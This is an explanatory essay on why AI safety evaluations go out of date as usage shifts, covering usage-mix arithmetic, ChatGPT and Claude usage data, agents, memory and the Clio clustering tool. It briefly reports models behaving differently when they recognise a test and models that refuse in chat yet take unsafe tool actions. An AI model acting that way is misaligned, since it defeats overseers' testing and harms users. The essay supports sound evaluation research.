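# Keeping safety evaluations current as people use AI assistants in new ways

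## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to go out of date?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to what a user types. The developer adds a chat window, standing instructions, filters, and often tools that let the model search the web, run code or send an email. Developers release new models every few months and test each one first.

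A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or fails to protect people, using a fixed scoring procedure. Usually the developer collects hundreds or thousands of prompts and has the model answer each one. A grader, which is another language model, then labels whether each answer shows a given kind of misbehaviour. The score is the share of answers that pass. A test suite is the full set of safety evaluations a developer runs before releasing a model. The suite in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, includes difficult requests for forbidden content, conversations with users under 18, requests that combine text and images, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

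Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a passed safety test as the start of an inference from how the model behaved on the test to how it will behave in conditions the test left out. The inference requires enough prompts to rule out luck, prompts that represent what users will really send, and good behaviour that carries over to other wordings of the same request. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, about one in 174. But this limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Extending it to real users' prompts requires an assumption connecting the two, because the model could give harmful answers to requests that are rare in the test but make up most of what people ask.

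A safety evaluation goes out of date when that connecting assumption stops being true. The test still runs, and its score is still correct for the prompts it contains, but people now use the assistant differently. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs a model now receives. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses a harsher term, "evaluation deception", for treating a result from a narrow test as evidence of broader safety. "Deception" seems too strong for most cases, since people can do this without intending to deceive anyone. A distribution shift also doesn't prove that there is danger. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), its importance depends on which inputs changed and how well the model handles them, and a change limited to rare but serious cases can matter even if average performance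 stays the same.

Sometimes the assumption holds well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the main GPT-5 chat model's score was 64% lower (better) than its predecessor's. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These are the developer's own figures for a single behaviour, and the trial ran around the same time as the test, so they give little evidence of whether the same messages would predict real use as well a year later.

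### How the usage mix sets the failure rate

Production traffic is the body of conversations that real users have with a released model. The usage mix is the share of that traffic that each kind of use takes up. Together with the model's failure rate in each kind of use, the mix determines how often the model fails overall:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here R is the overall failure rate, w₁ is the share of traffic in the first kind of use, f₁ is the model's failure rate in that use, and so on through all n kinds. The shares add up to 100%. Reliability engineers call the usage mix the "operational profile", and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies their method to assistants. Zhao says that reliability claims complement safety arguments and do not replace them, but the same arithmetic works for safety if "failure" means a harmful or unprotective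 response.

To see what the formula implies, suppose an assistant has three uses and its developer has accurately measured the failure rate in each. Over a year, the model stays the same, but people start using it differently.

| Kind of use (invented figures) | Failure rate | Share at release | Adds to overall rate | Share a year later | Adds to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06 points | 30% | 0.03 points |
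| Questions about health | 0.5% | 30% | 0.15 points | 40% | 0.20 points |
| Support in personal distress | 2% | 10% | 0.20 points | 30% | 0.60 points |
| All traffic | | 100% | 0.41% | 100% | 0.83% |

The overall rate has doubled, from 4,100 failures per million conversations to 8,300. Almost all of the increase comes from support in personal distress, a high-stakes use, where a bad answer or action can seriously harm someone. If the developer ran the suite again, it would return the same three failure rates as before. In this case, the developer can update the overall rate with a simple calculation using the new shares.

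If a fourth use that no test covers then takes 2% of traffic, and the other three shrink in proportion, those three contribute 0.81 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The new use adds 2% times its own failure rate, which nobody has measured. If the model handles the new use as well as it edits text, that adds 0.002 points, too little to notice. If it fails one time in five, that adds 0.4 points, about as much as the assistant's entire failure rate at release. If every answer fails, that adds 2 points, for a total of 2.81%. This last case is unlikely, but the developer can't use the suite to determine where in that range the actual rate falls.

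The size of the first effect depends on how unevenly a model performs. If it failed equally often in every use, the mix of uses would make no difference. Zhao cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A weighted average of those scores gives 87% for someone who asks the easier kind nine-tenths of the time and 59% for someone with the opposite mix. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 across several such mixes and finds that the mix matters a good deal for GPT-4o but little for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mixes were hypothetical, and the questions tested reading comprehension rather than safety. Still, the comparison shows that a developer cannot assume in advance that a shift in use is harmless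 or that it is serious.

The meaning of the result depends on the unit of measurement and the severity of the failures. Prevalence, or how often something occurs, can be a share of messages, conversations or people, and these shares can differ widely. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which counted four bad cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had drawn five answers to each prompt, so nobody can work out from the report how often a single answer was bad, which is what a user would want to know. The sum also counts a careless remark the same as encouragement to someone in a suicidal crisis, so it makes sense to calculate it separately for each kind of harm.

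In practice, developers rarely have the failure rates that the formula requires. Most safety evaluations are designed to find faults, so developers deliberately weight them towards hard cases. The main set of prompts in the GPT-6 Astra suite consists of cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such a test can show that one model is better than another or that a known weakness has returned, but not how often users will meet a failure. Zhao illustrates the difference with a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble on average once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2.

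### Three ways in which use outgrows a suite

In the simplest case, shown in the table, the mix of uses changes while the kinds of use stay the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) list some of the causes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, including new applications, world events, new connections to outside software and the seasons. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, so an assistant can change the mix of requests it receives. Researchers have measured such changes, and some were large.

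People can also start using a model in a way that no test covers, and reweighting the old results cannot fill that gap. This happened to OpenAI before ChatGPT existed. In June 2020 the company began letting outside developers build products on GPT-3, an early language model. It prepared for the abuses that research had led it to expect, mainly political disinformation and later malicious code. Because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading texts, it capped the length of the model's output. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. The length cap had little effect on violations of the rules.

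In the same post, OpenAI wrote that existing benchmarks, the public test sets that researchers share, were "often not reflective of the safety and misuse risks we see in practice". Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others lumped everything together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although the model was used for writing. Their prompts were unlike those real users wrote, and they left out kinds of output, such as erotic content, that the company had found to be associated with misuse. OpenAI had an interest in presenting release as a way to learn about safety, and it published no counts by category, so the scale of the mismatch is unknown. Still, the observation is more credible because OpenAI was admitting that its own forecasts had been wrong.

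The hardest change to notice is a familiar request in a new setting. The kind of use is on the list, its share may be steady, and a test covers it, but the failure rate from that test no longer applies. Tools are the clearest case. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had matching versions, one in plain chat and one with tools for actions such as wiring money or changing a student's grade. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe action when the same model had tools, depending on the model. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had earlier found the same divergence between what models say and what they do.

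The percentages do not apply to the leading assistants of late 2026, because the five models tested were modest-sized open models, some from 2024. The versions with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Explicit safety reminders in the model's instructions sometimes helped a great deal. They cut the share from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Gupta and colleagues adapted their tools from the earlier one. Still, the studies establish that a refusal in chat is weak evidence about how a model will act. At least one developer now tests the two separately, with evaluations in the GPT-6 Astra suite that score what the model does as well as what it writes.

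Memory raises a similar problem. Many assistants now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, whereas a typical test prompt arrives with no history. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that, in most categories, harmful requests succeeded more often when assistants had ordinary, innocent memories of the user than when they had none. Systems that stored detailed episodes did worst, while those that kept only abstract summaries were only slightly less safe than assistants without memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory gave more unsafe responses in total than an agent without it that processed the same emails. However, the topics of the emails changed along the way, so the running totals alone do not show that accumulating memories made the agents steadily less safe.

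Long conversations change what can go wrong, even when the assistant has no new features. OpenAI describes tests about self-harm and violence in which the conversation as a whole reveals what the user may intend, but typically no single message does. A model could pass every test in a suite of single messages without being tested on whether it recognizes intent that emerges over a conversation.

One response is to use finer categories, so that "requests about money, in chat" and "requests about money, with access to a bank account" become separate terms in the sum. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping requests of about equal difficulty and estimating each group's share from a log of use, with a margin of uncertainty that narrows as the log grows. Finer groups need more data and more tests, and someone has to suspect that the setting matters before splitting a category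 by it.

### Other reasons a test loses its value

A test can stop being useful even when people's habits don't change. One cause is saturation, when models all score near the top. By August 2025, recent OpenAI models had nearly perfect scores on the company's standard set of forbidden requests, and OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing the results because they no longer registered small changes in safety. A year later, for the same reason, it dropped two more tests, which measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material. Test questions may also leak into a model's training data, so that a good score reflects memory. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies such leaks. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

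These faults need different repairs. A saturated test needs harder prompts and a leaked one needs fresh prompts, but neither repair helps if the new prompts still reflect how people used the assistant last year. OpenAI addressed both difficulty and relevance when it replaced its saturated set with harder, multi-turn conversations modelled on production data. The new set will resemble real use less as people find new things to ask.

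## How has what people ask of assistants changed?

The most detailed early evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard University. It covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. A classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories fixed in advance, labelled one message at a time with up to ten earlier messages as context, so no researcher had to read anyone's conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives it as 1.5 million conversations, which seems to confuse messages with conversations.

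Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. The number of work messages still grew 3.4-fold over that year, while the number of other messages grew eightfold. If the failure rate in work conversations had stayed the same, the number of failures in them would have more than tripled, even though their share of the traffic shrank.

More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from existing users changing their habits, and the rest from differences between older and newer users. A developer therefore can't predict the usage mix only from who has signed up. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people who joined between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker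 evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, and that total can't fall.

### OpenAI's monthly series

OpenAI now publishes monthly usage figures as Signals. The latest release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), came out on October 26, 2026 and covers July 2024 to September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), it includes only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage for themselves. A classifier labels one million messages a month from accounts with a declared age of 18 or over. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examined all 24 data files and found large changes.

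| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
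| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Practical guidance covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. It has been the largest category every month since March 2025, mainly because writing's share fell. Writing lost 12.7 percentage points over the period, while practical guidance gained only two.

The increase in information-seeking looks smaller in this release than in earlier data. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, a report on the 2025 paper, describes a rise from 14% to 24% of use in a year. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information-seeking at about one message in five in the new figures, roughly level with writing. The new release and the 2025 paper also differ on non-work use. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) notes that non-work use in the new series rises from 48.4% in July 2024 to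 67.8% in September 2026, whereas in the paper it had already passed 70% by June 2025.

The gap arose when OpenAI revised the series. Version 1.0 used 100,000 messages a month. For version 3.0, OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 to one million and recalculated the earlier months. A bigger sample gives steadier figures for small groups, such as users in a single US state, but it can't explain a gap of several points in a global total. Even with 100,000 messages, chance would usually move a share near 50% by no more than about 0.3 points. The classifier's instructions can't explain the gap either, because they haven't changed since the paper. A different pool of accounts, or a newer model applying the same instructions, could produce a gap of this size. Trends are safe to read only within one version, because joining the old series to the new one shows a fall in non-work use and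 information-seeking after mid-2025 that may reflect only the change in measurement.

The categories are a bigger problem for safety work. Under the instructions, which OpenAI printed in full with version 1.0, the classifier picks "the capability the user is clearly interested in", meaning the kind of help they want. In the examples, this splits emotional use across several categories. A request for tips on reducing stress goes under health, fitness, beauty and self-care, along with a question about eyebrows. "Im feeling worried" goes under relationships and personal reflection. A request for the model to be the user's "AI girlfriend" goes under games and role-play, along with a fantasy adventure. These categories belong to two broad topics, and a distressed person's request for help wording a message to a friend would probably fall under a third, writing. Emotional use could therefore grow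 a good deal without any one topic growing much. The scheme comes from economists studying work and economic value, and it suits that purpose better than safety work.

### Health and emotional support

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorts conversations by subject, which groups together conversations that OpenAI's scheme spreads across categories. The researchers recruited a panel of 73,852 American volunteers, who let them study what the volunteers had asked ChatGPT from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model read the person's side of each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28.

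Health and medicine was the most common main subject, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and making images. The figure rose to 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health content and the researchers counted emotional support as part of health. A conversation about a work schedule in which someone mentions their insomnia might count toward the second figure but not the first. The wider count is probably more useful for safety, since bad advice about insomnia can do harm even when insomnia isn't the main subject.

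Emotional support was the most common kind of health conversation, making up 20% of them and about 4.4% of all conversations. Users asked a question in four out of five health conversations and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

The mix of requests also varies by time of day and time of year. Conversations about health peak at about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few clinics are open. Questions about schoolwork climb in late August and fall by half over the winter break. A developer who sampled conversations in the last week of December would therefore see a different mix from one who sampled in October, even if there had been no lasting change in use.

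One year of data can't show whether health use has grown over several years. The closest evidence of a trend covers only use at work. OpenAI (2026) listed health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026.

Surveys can record people's own account of why they asked, which conversation data lacks. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026. Respondents' reasons included diagnosing themselves and learning more about lab results or treatments. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. This is weak evidence that the information was right, because a person given a confident but mistaken diagnosis may also find it helpful. The answers do show that some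 people use assistants in place of a clinician's judgement, at least at first, which is riskier than reading up on a condition a doctor has already diagnosed.

### Messages, conversations and people

Emotional support accounts for a small share of messages to assistants, but many people use assistants for it. In the 2025 ChatGPT sample, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people, representative of the UK population, in which 33% reported using assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. It also cites a survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK and an OpenAI estimate of how many users show signs of a crisis. Together with the Rutgers figures, these are five measures of prevalence in different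 units.

| What the researchers counted | Unit | Prevalence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Conversations in a year | about 4.4% | Calculated from Rutgers University |
| Health as a main or secondary subject | People, at least once in a year | 49% | Rutgers University |
| Emotional support, companionship or social conversation | People, by their own account | 33% | UK survey cited by Peart and colleagues |
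| Support for mental health or wellbeing | People, by their own account | 37% | Mental Health UK survey cited by Peart and colleagues |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users in a given week | 0.15% | OpenAI estimate cited by Peart and colleagues |

A little arithmetic shows how the small and large numbers fit together. Suppose a share p of people use an assistant for some purpose, those people have k conversations a year about it, and the average person has c conversations a year about everything. The purpose then takes up this share of all conversations:

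s = p × k / c

The Rutgers adults averaged about 52 conversations each over the year. If 33% of them had sought emotional support, they would have needed only about seven such conversations each to make up 4.4% of the total. The UK survey and the US panel measured different things, so seven is just an illustration. Still, it shows that a third of people can use an assistant for something that makes up only about a twentieth of all conversations.

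A topic's share of messages can also differ from its share of conversations. If conversations about distress run longer than average, they will make up a larger share of messages than of conversations, and if they run shorter, a smaller one. This matters because summaries of the 2025 paper switch between "messages" and "conversations". Even the paper's abstract gives the three largest topics (practical guidance, information-seeking and writing) as nearly 80% "of all conversations", although the classifier had labelled messages.

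The share of people also depends on the length of the period. OpenAI's 0.15% is for one week. The figure for a whole year would still be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. The actual annual figure lies between these two and can't be calculated from a weekly figure alone. OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users in 2025, and 0.15% of them is about a million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, or about half a million people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

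To predict how often its model will fail, a developer needs to know each use's share of conversations or messages, because each one is another chance to fail. The share of people who use the model for something is often a better guide to whether that use deserves its own test. A developer that ranked uses by message volume would put relationships and personal reflection far below editing, and might leave that use out of its test suite even though a third of its users rely on the model for it.

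### Assistants that act

There is less usage data on agents, which are assistants that carry out a task in many steps through tools, often without checking with the user at each step. The best evidence in 2026 concerns programming and comes mostly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 users of Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The value of the typical task rose about 25% over those seven months as people handed over larger jobs, with increases in almost every kind of work. In the same report, Anthropic says that users averaged 20 hours per week, and that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

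These numbers come from a company that sells a coding agent, and none of them is a share of all assistant use. The GitHub figure counts projects, so a project an agent edited once may count the same as one an agent wrote entirely. Even so, a doubling in well under a year is fast compared with the changes in chat.

The September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compared people chatting on the Claude.ai website with businesses using the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. It found that 77% of business API uses were automation, where the model does a whole task rather than working through it with a person. The figure for Claude.ai was about 50%. The March 2026 edition, which sampled use from February 5 to 12, found that collaborative use had risen slightly in both places since the previous report (Anthropic,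 2026). The growth of agents therefore doesn't mean that every kind of user is delegating more.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the February sample held one million conversations and that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 19% of traffic, down from 24% three months earlier. An unchanged test suite that covered only the most common tasks would have lost about a fifth of its coverage over that period. Coding was still the largest use at 35%, but it was moving from the website to the API, where Claude Code makes up a growing share.

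Technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of ChatGPT messages. This could mean that people program less with OpenAI's models, or that they have moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Signals leaves out. Given what has happened at Anthropic, the second explanation seems at least partly right. If so, some technical work has moved from the best-measured product to one where the model can change files and run programs.

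Anthropic has begun to close this gap. For the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled often enough to follow use hour by hour and added a classifier that identifies what each conversation produces. It reports API use separately from chat and Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer office tasks. It has also started surveying users, since conversation records can't show what happens after a session ends.

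### Which changes alter what can go wrong

Some of these shifts matter little for safety. If people ask for help with fewer emails, the developer can worry less about a task that was already easy. A change in the mix of first names doesn't show how often the model fails.

The move from writing to advice matters more because it changes who can catch a mistake. Someone who asks for a shorter paragraph can read the result and judge it, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't check the answer. People also often use ChatGPT outside their own expertise at work. In the OpenAI report *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. The figure was 43.5% among messages tied to a particular occupation. According to Rijo, the most common thing Americans ask ChatGPT for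 at work is help making decisions, at about one request in five.

Users seldom question an assistant's answers during the conversation. In the Rutgers University panel, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and 53% of those concerned the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of these political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. They may have checked the answers elsewhere afterwards, which the researchers couldn't see. But developers shouldn't count on users to notice errors about benefits or immigration papers, so tests for such uses need to score whether the answer is correct as well as whether the model should have refused.

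OpenAI reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. A suite written only in English wouldn't test the model in most users' main language. Image requests have also grown, bringing harms that a text-only test can't detect, such as a convincing fake photograph of a real person.

The growing use of agents changes the kind of harm assistants can do more than any other shift in use. A wrong answer in chat usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can delete a file or send money itself. The experiments on matched requests showed that good behaviour in chat carries over poorly to tool use, so a rise in agent use calls for new tests.

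### Who is missing from the figures

Signals leaves out business accounts, so it probably understates business use, as OpenAI acknowledges. It also leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. Someone who talks to an assistant about abuse, an illness or a crime has more reason than most to do either, so the published shares of sensitive use are probably too low. The Rutgers panel has a similar weakness, because everyone in it agreed to show their conversations to researchers.

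Children are missing from both. Yet in a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, which Peart and colleagues cite, 13.1% had used an assistant for mental health advice. OpenAI's test suite includes conversations with under-18s, but outsiders can't judge whether those tests resemble what teenagers ask, because no usage figures for that age group have been published.

Nearly all the conversation data comes from ChatGPT and Claude. None of these studies has comparable figures for Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, or for companion apps, which people use specifically for emotional contact. Surveys can reach users of every provider, but they depend on memory and on what each person takes "emotional support" to mean, and they can't show what the assistant replied. People who run open models on their own computers are the hardest to count, since their conversations never reach a developer.

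## How do clustering systems find uses that nobody listed in advance?

A classifier can return only the categories on its list. When people begin using an assistant for something new, their conversations are labeled "other" or given the closest existing label, and the published share of each category may hardly change. A new use can also be split across several labels, as emotional support is in OpenAI's scheme.

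Usage clustering starts with a program that groups similar conversations, and then a model or a person decides what each group has in common. The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) ran it on a million Claude.ai conversations from October 2024 and obtained thousands of groups. Some were predictable, such as debugging code. Others would probably not have been on anyone's list, such as asking Claude to act as Dungeon Master (the narrator and referee of a tabletop role-playing game) or to help interpret dreams and altered states of consciousness.

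### From conversations to named groups

Six invented conversations show what each step does. In three of them, the user wants to stop taking an antidepressant without a doctor, which can cause withdrawal symptoms. In the other three, the user is a runner.

| | What the user asks for | Label in a fixed scheme | Summary | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A spreadsheet that takes their antidepressant from 40 mg to zero | Data analysis | Plan to stop taking an antidepressant | (1, 2) |
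| B | Whether they can open a capsule and throw half away | Health | Reduce an antidepressant dose at home | (2, 1) |
| C | A text telling their sister they've quit their antidepressants and feel awful | Writing | Tell a relative about stopping an antidepressant | (3, 3) |
| D | A spreadsheet for marathon training | Data analysis | Plan training for a marathon | (7, 8) |
| E | Whether they can run with sore shins | Health | Decide whether to run with a minor injury | (8, 6) |
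| F | A text telling their running club they'll miss Sunday | Writing | Tell a running club about missing a session | (9, 7) |

The fixed scheme pairs A with D, B with E and C with F. Nobody looking at those pairs would learn that people are stopping their medicine on their own.

Clio begins by extracting "facets", which are attributes of each conversation. An ordinary program counts the turns. A model extracts the other facets by reading the conversation and answering a fixed question for each, such as what the user's overall request was. In 2024 this model was Claude 3 Haiku, which was small and cheap. Anthropic told it to answer in English, in at most two sentences, and to leave out names and other identifying details. Because the answers are all in English, the same request made in Georgian and in Spanish should produce similar text.

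Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meaning close together. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers, but the table gives each conversation only two so that it can be plotted as a point on a map. Clio embeds the summary rather than the conversation, so the question each summary answers determines which conversations end up close together. Someone still has to choose that question, even though clustering doesn't need a list of possible answers. If Anthropic had asked about the user's prompting style, A might have landed beside D.

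The grouping itself uses k-means, an algorithm from the early days of computing. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k starting centres, usually at random. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each round reduces this total, or leaves it the same:

J = sum, over all conversations, of (distance from the conversation to its group's centre)²

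With k = 2 and the starting centres on B and C, A joins B, and the three runners join C, which is nearer to them than B is. The new averages are (1.5, 1.5) and (6.75, 6). C is now much closer to the first centre, so it joins A and B. The centres shift to (2, 2) and (8, 7), nothing changes after that, and J is 8. The algorithm has grouped the antidepressant conversations together, although nobody had a category for them.

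Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 50 summaries drawn at random from each group and 50 from just outside it, then wrote a two-sentence description of the group and a name of at most ten words. The outside examples help it find a name that sets the group apart. If a nearby group is about side effects, "Stop antidepressants without a doctor" is more useful than "Ask about antidepressants". In a real run, Clio would discard a group of three because it requires a minimum number of conversations and accounts per group to protect privacy.

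Thousands of groups are too many to read through, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions and collects them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader headings for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every small group to the heading that fits best, and then renames the headings to match what they now contain. The number of groups shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next:

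factor = (number of top groups ÷ number of base groups)^(1/(levels − 1))

With 1,000 base groups, 10 top groups and three levels, each level has a tenth as many groups as the one below it, so the middle level has 100. An analyst can browse the groups as a tree or a map and colour them by another facet, such as language or growth rate.

The top level can be too broad to reveal a new use. Tamkin and colleagues traced several conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. One person wanted to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Another asked for things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". The two conversations were in sensible, separate base groups, but both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst looking for a new use has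 to read the lower levels, which contain most of the material.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for extracting the facets.

### How well did it work in 2024?

Anthropic's staff first checked the steps by hand. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries, half drawn at random and half from those flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were summaries of long conversations that left out some of the topics. The staff then reviewed 5,904 conversations in 183 groups and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

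These checks tested each step separately, so they could not show whether small errors add up across steps. To test that, Anthropic needed conversations whose topics it already knew. Staff wrote down 20 broad topics, and Claude invented narrower subjects within each, wrote user requests in 15 languages and continued the conversations. This produced 19,476 synthetic conversations. Clio summarised and grouped them without seeing the topics, and then assigned each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing.

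Clio did worse on the subjects that matter most for safety. It scored 84% on a similar set of 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the test conversations, and partly to overlapping topics, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

The 94% is also weaker evidence about discovery than it looks. For the last step, Clio had the correct list of 20 topics, which an analyst looking for an unlisted use would not have. Each topic had nearly a thousand conversations on average, so the score doesn't show how well Clio handles a use with only thirty. Claude also wrote the conversations it then summarised, which probably made them tidier than what real people type.

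Anthropic ran a version in which Clio created its own top-level groups, but judged the result by eye and gave no score. Most groups were sensible, but Clio put a sizeable share of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where few readers would think to look for them.

Differences between languages were small. Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian, with Spanish at 95.0%, Hindi at 94.1% and Arabic at 93.9%. With about 1,300 conversations per language, chance can move a score by more than a point, so the order of the languages in the middle is unreliable, though the gap between English and Georgian is probably real. The test didn't cover slang or mixed languages, which are common in real chats.

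### What Anthropic has built on Clio

In February 2025 Anthropic used Clio to launch its Economic Index. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) put the sample at around a million conversations over seven days. The January 2026 edition added "primitives" (Anthropic, 2026), fixed questions that Claude answers about each transcript, such as how much autonomy the user gave it and whether it succeeded.

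The June edition sampled more frequently, so analysts could track individual groups over time. Anthropic reports that groups about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study their own questions. The core method has not changed much. Claude still answers questions about each conversation, and the tool still clusters open-ended answers using embeddings and k-means. It counts the answers to multiple-choice questions without clustering them.

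Anthropic's guidance for those researchers, in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), describes the tool's errors more frankly than the 2024 paper does. It still relies on the 2024 figure of 3% misplaced conversations, and it adds that the published accuracy figures apply only to groups based on topic. The 2024 paper did not validate the tool for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which safety teams often want to ask.

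### How a rare use disappears

The data do not determine the right number of groups, k. Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation blend into one another, so every boundary is partly arbitrary. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample but keeps the values secret, because someone planning coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without it forming its own group. For *Urania*, a Google study, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a simplified version of Clio because Anthropic had not published the code. They chose k so that groups averaged about 150 conversations.

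At that setting, a sample of 100,000 conversations gives about 670 groups, averaging about 150 conversations each. If one conversation in 10,000 is about stopping an antidepressant without medical help, the sample contains about ten of them, and they will probably end up in a larger group about medicines. A sample of a million contains about a hundred, which is not far below the average group size, so they have a fair chance of forming their own group if the analyst raises k in proportion to the sample.

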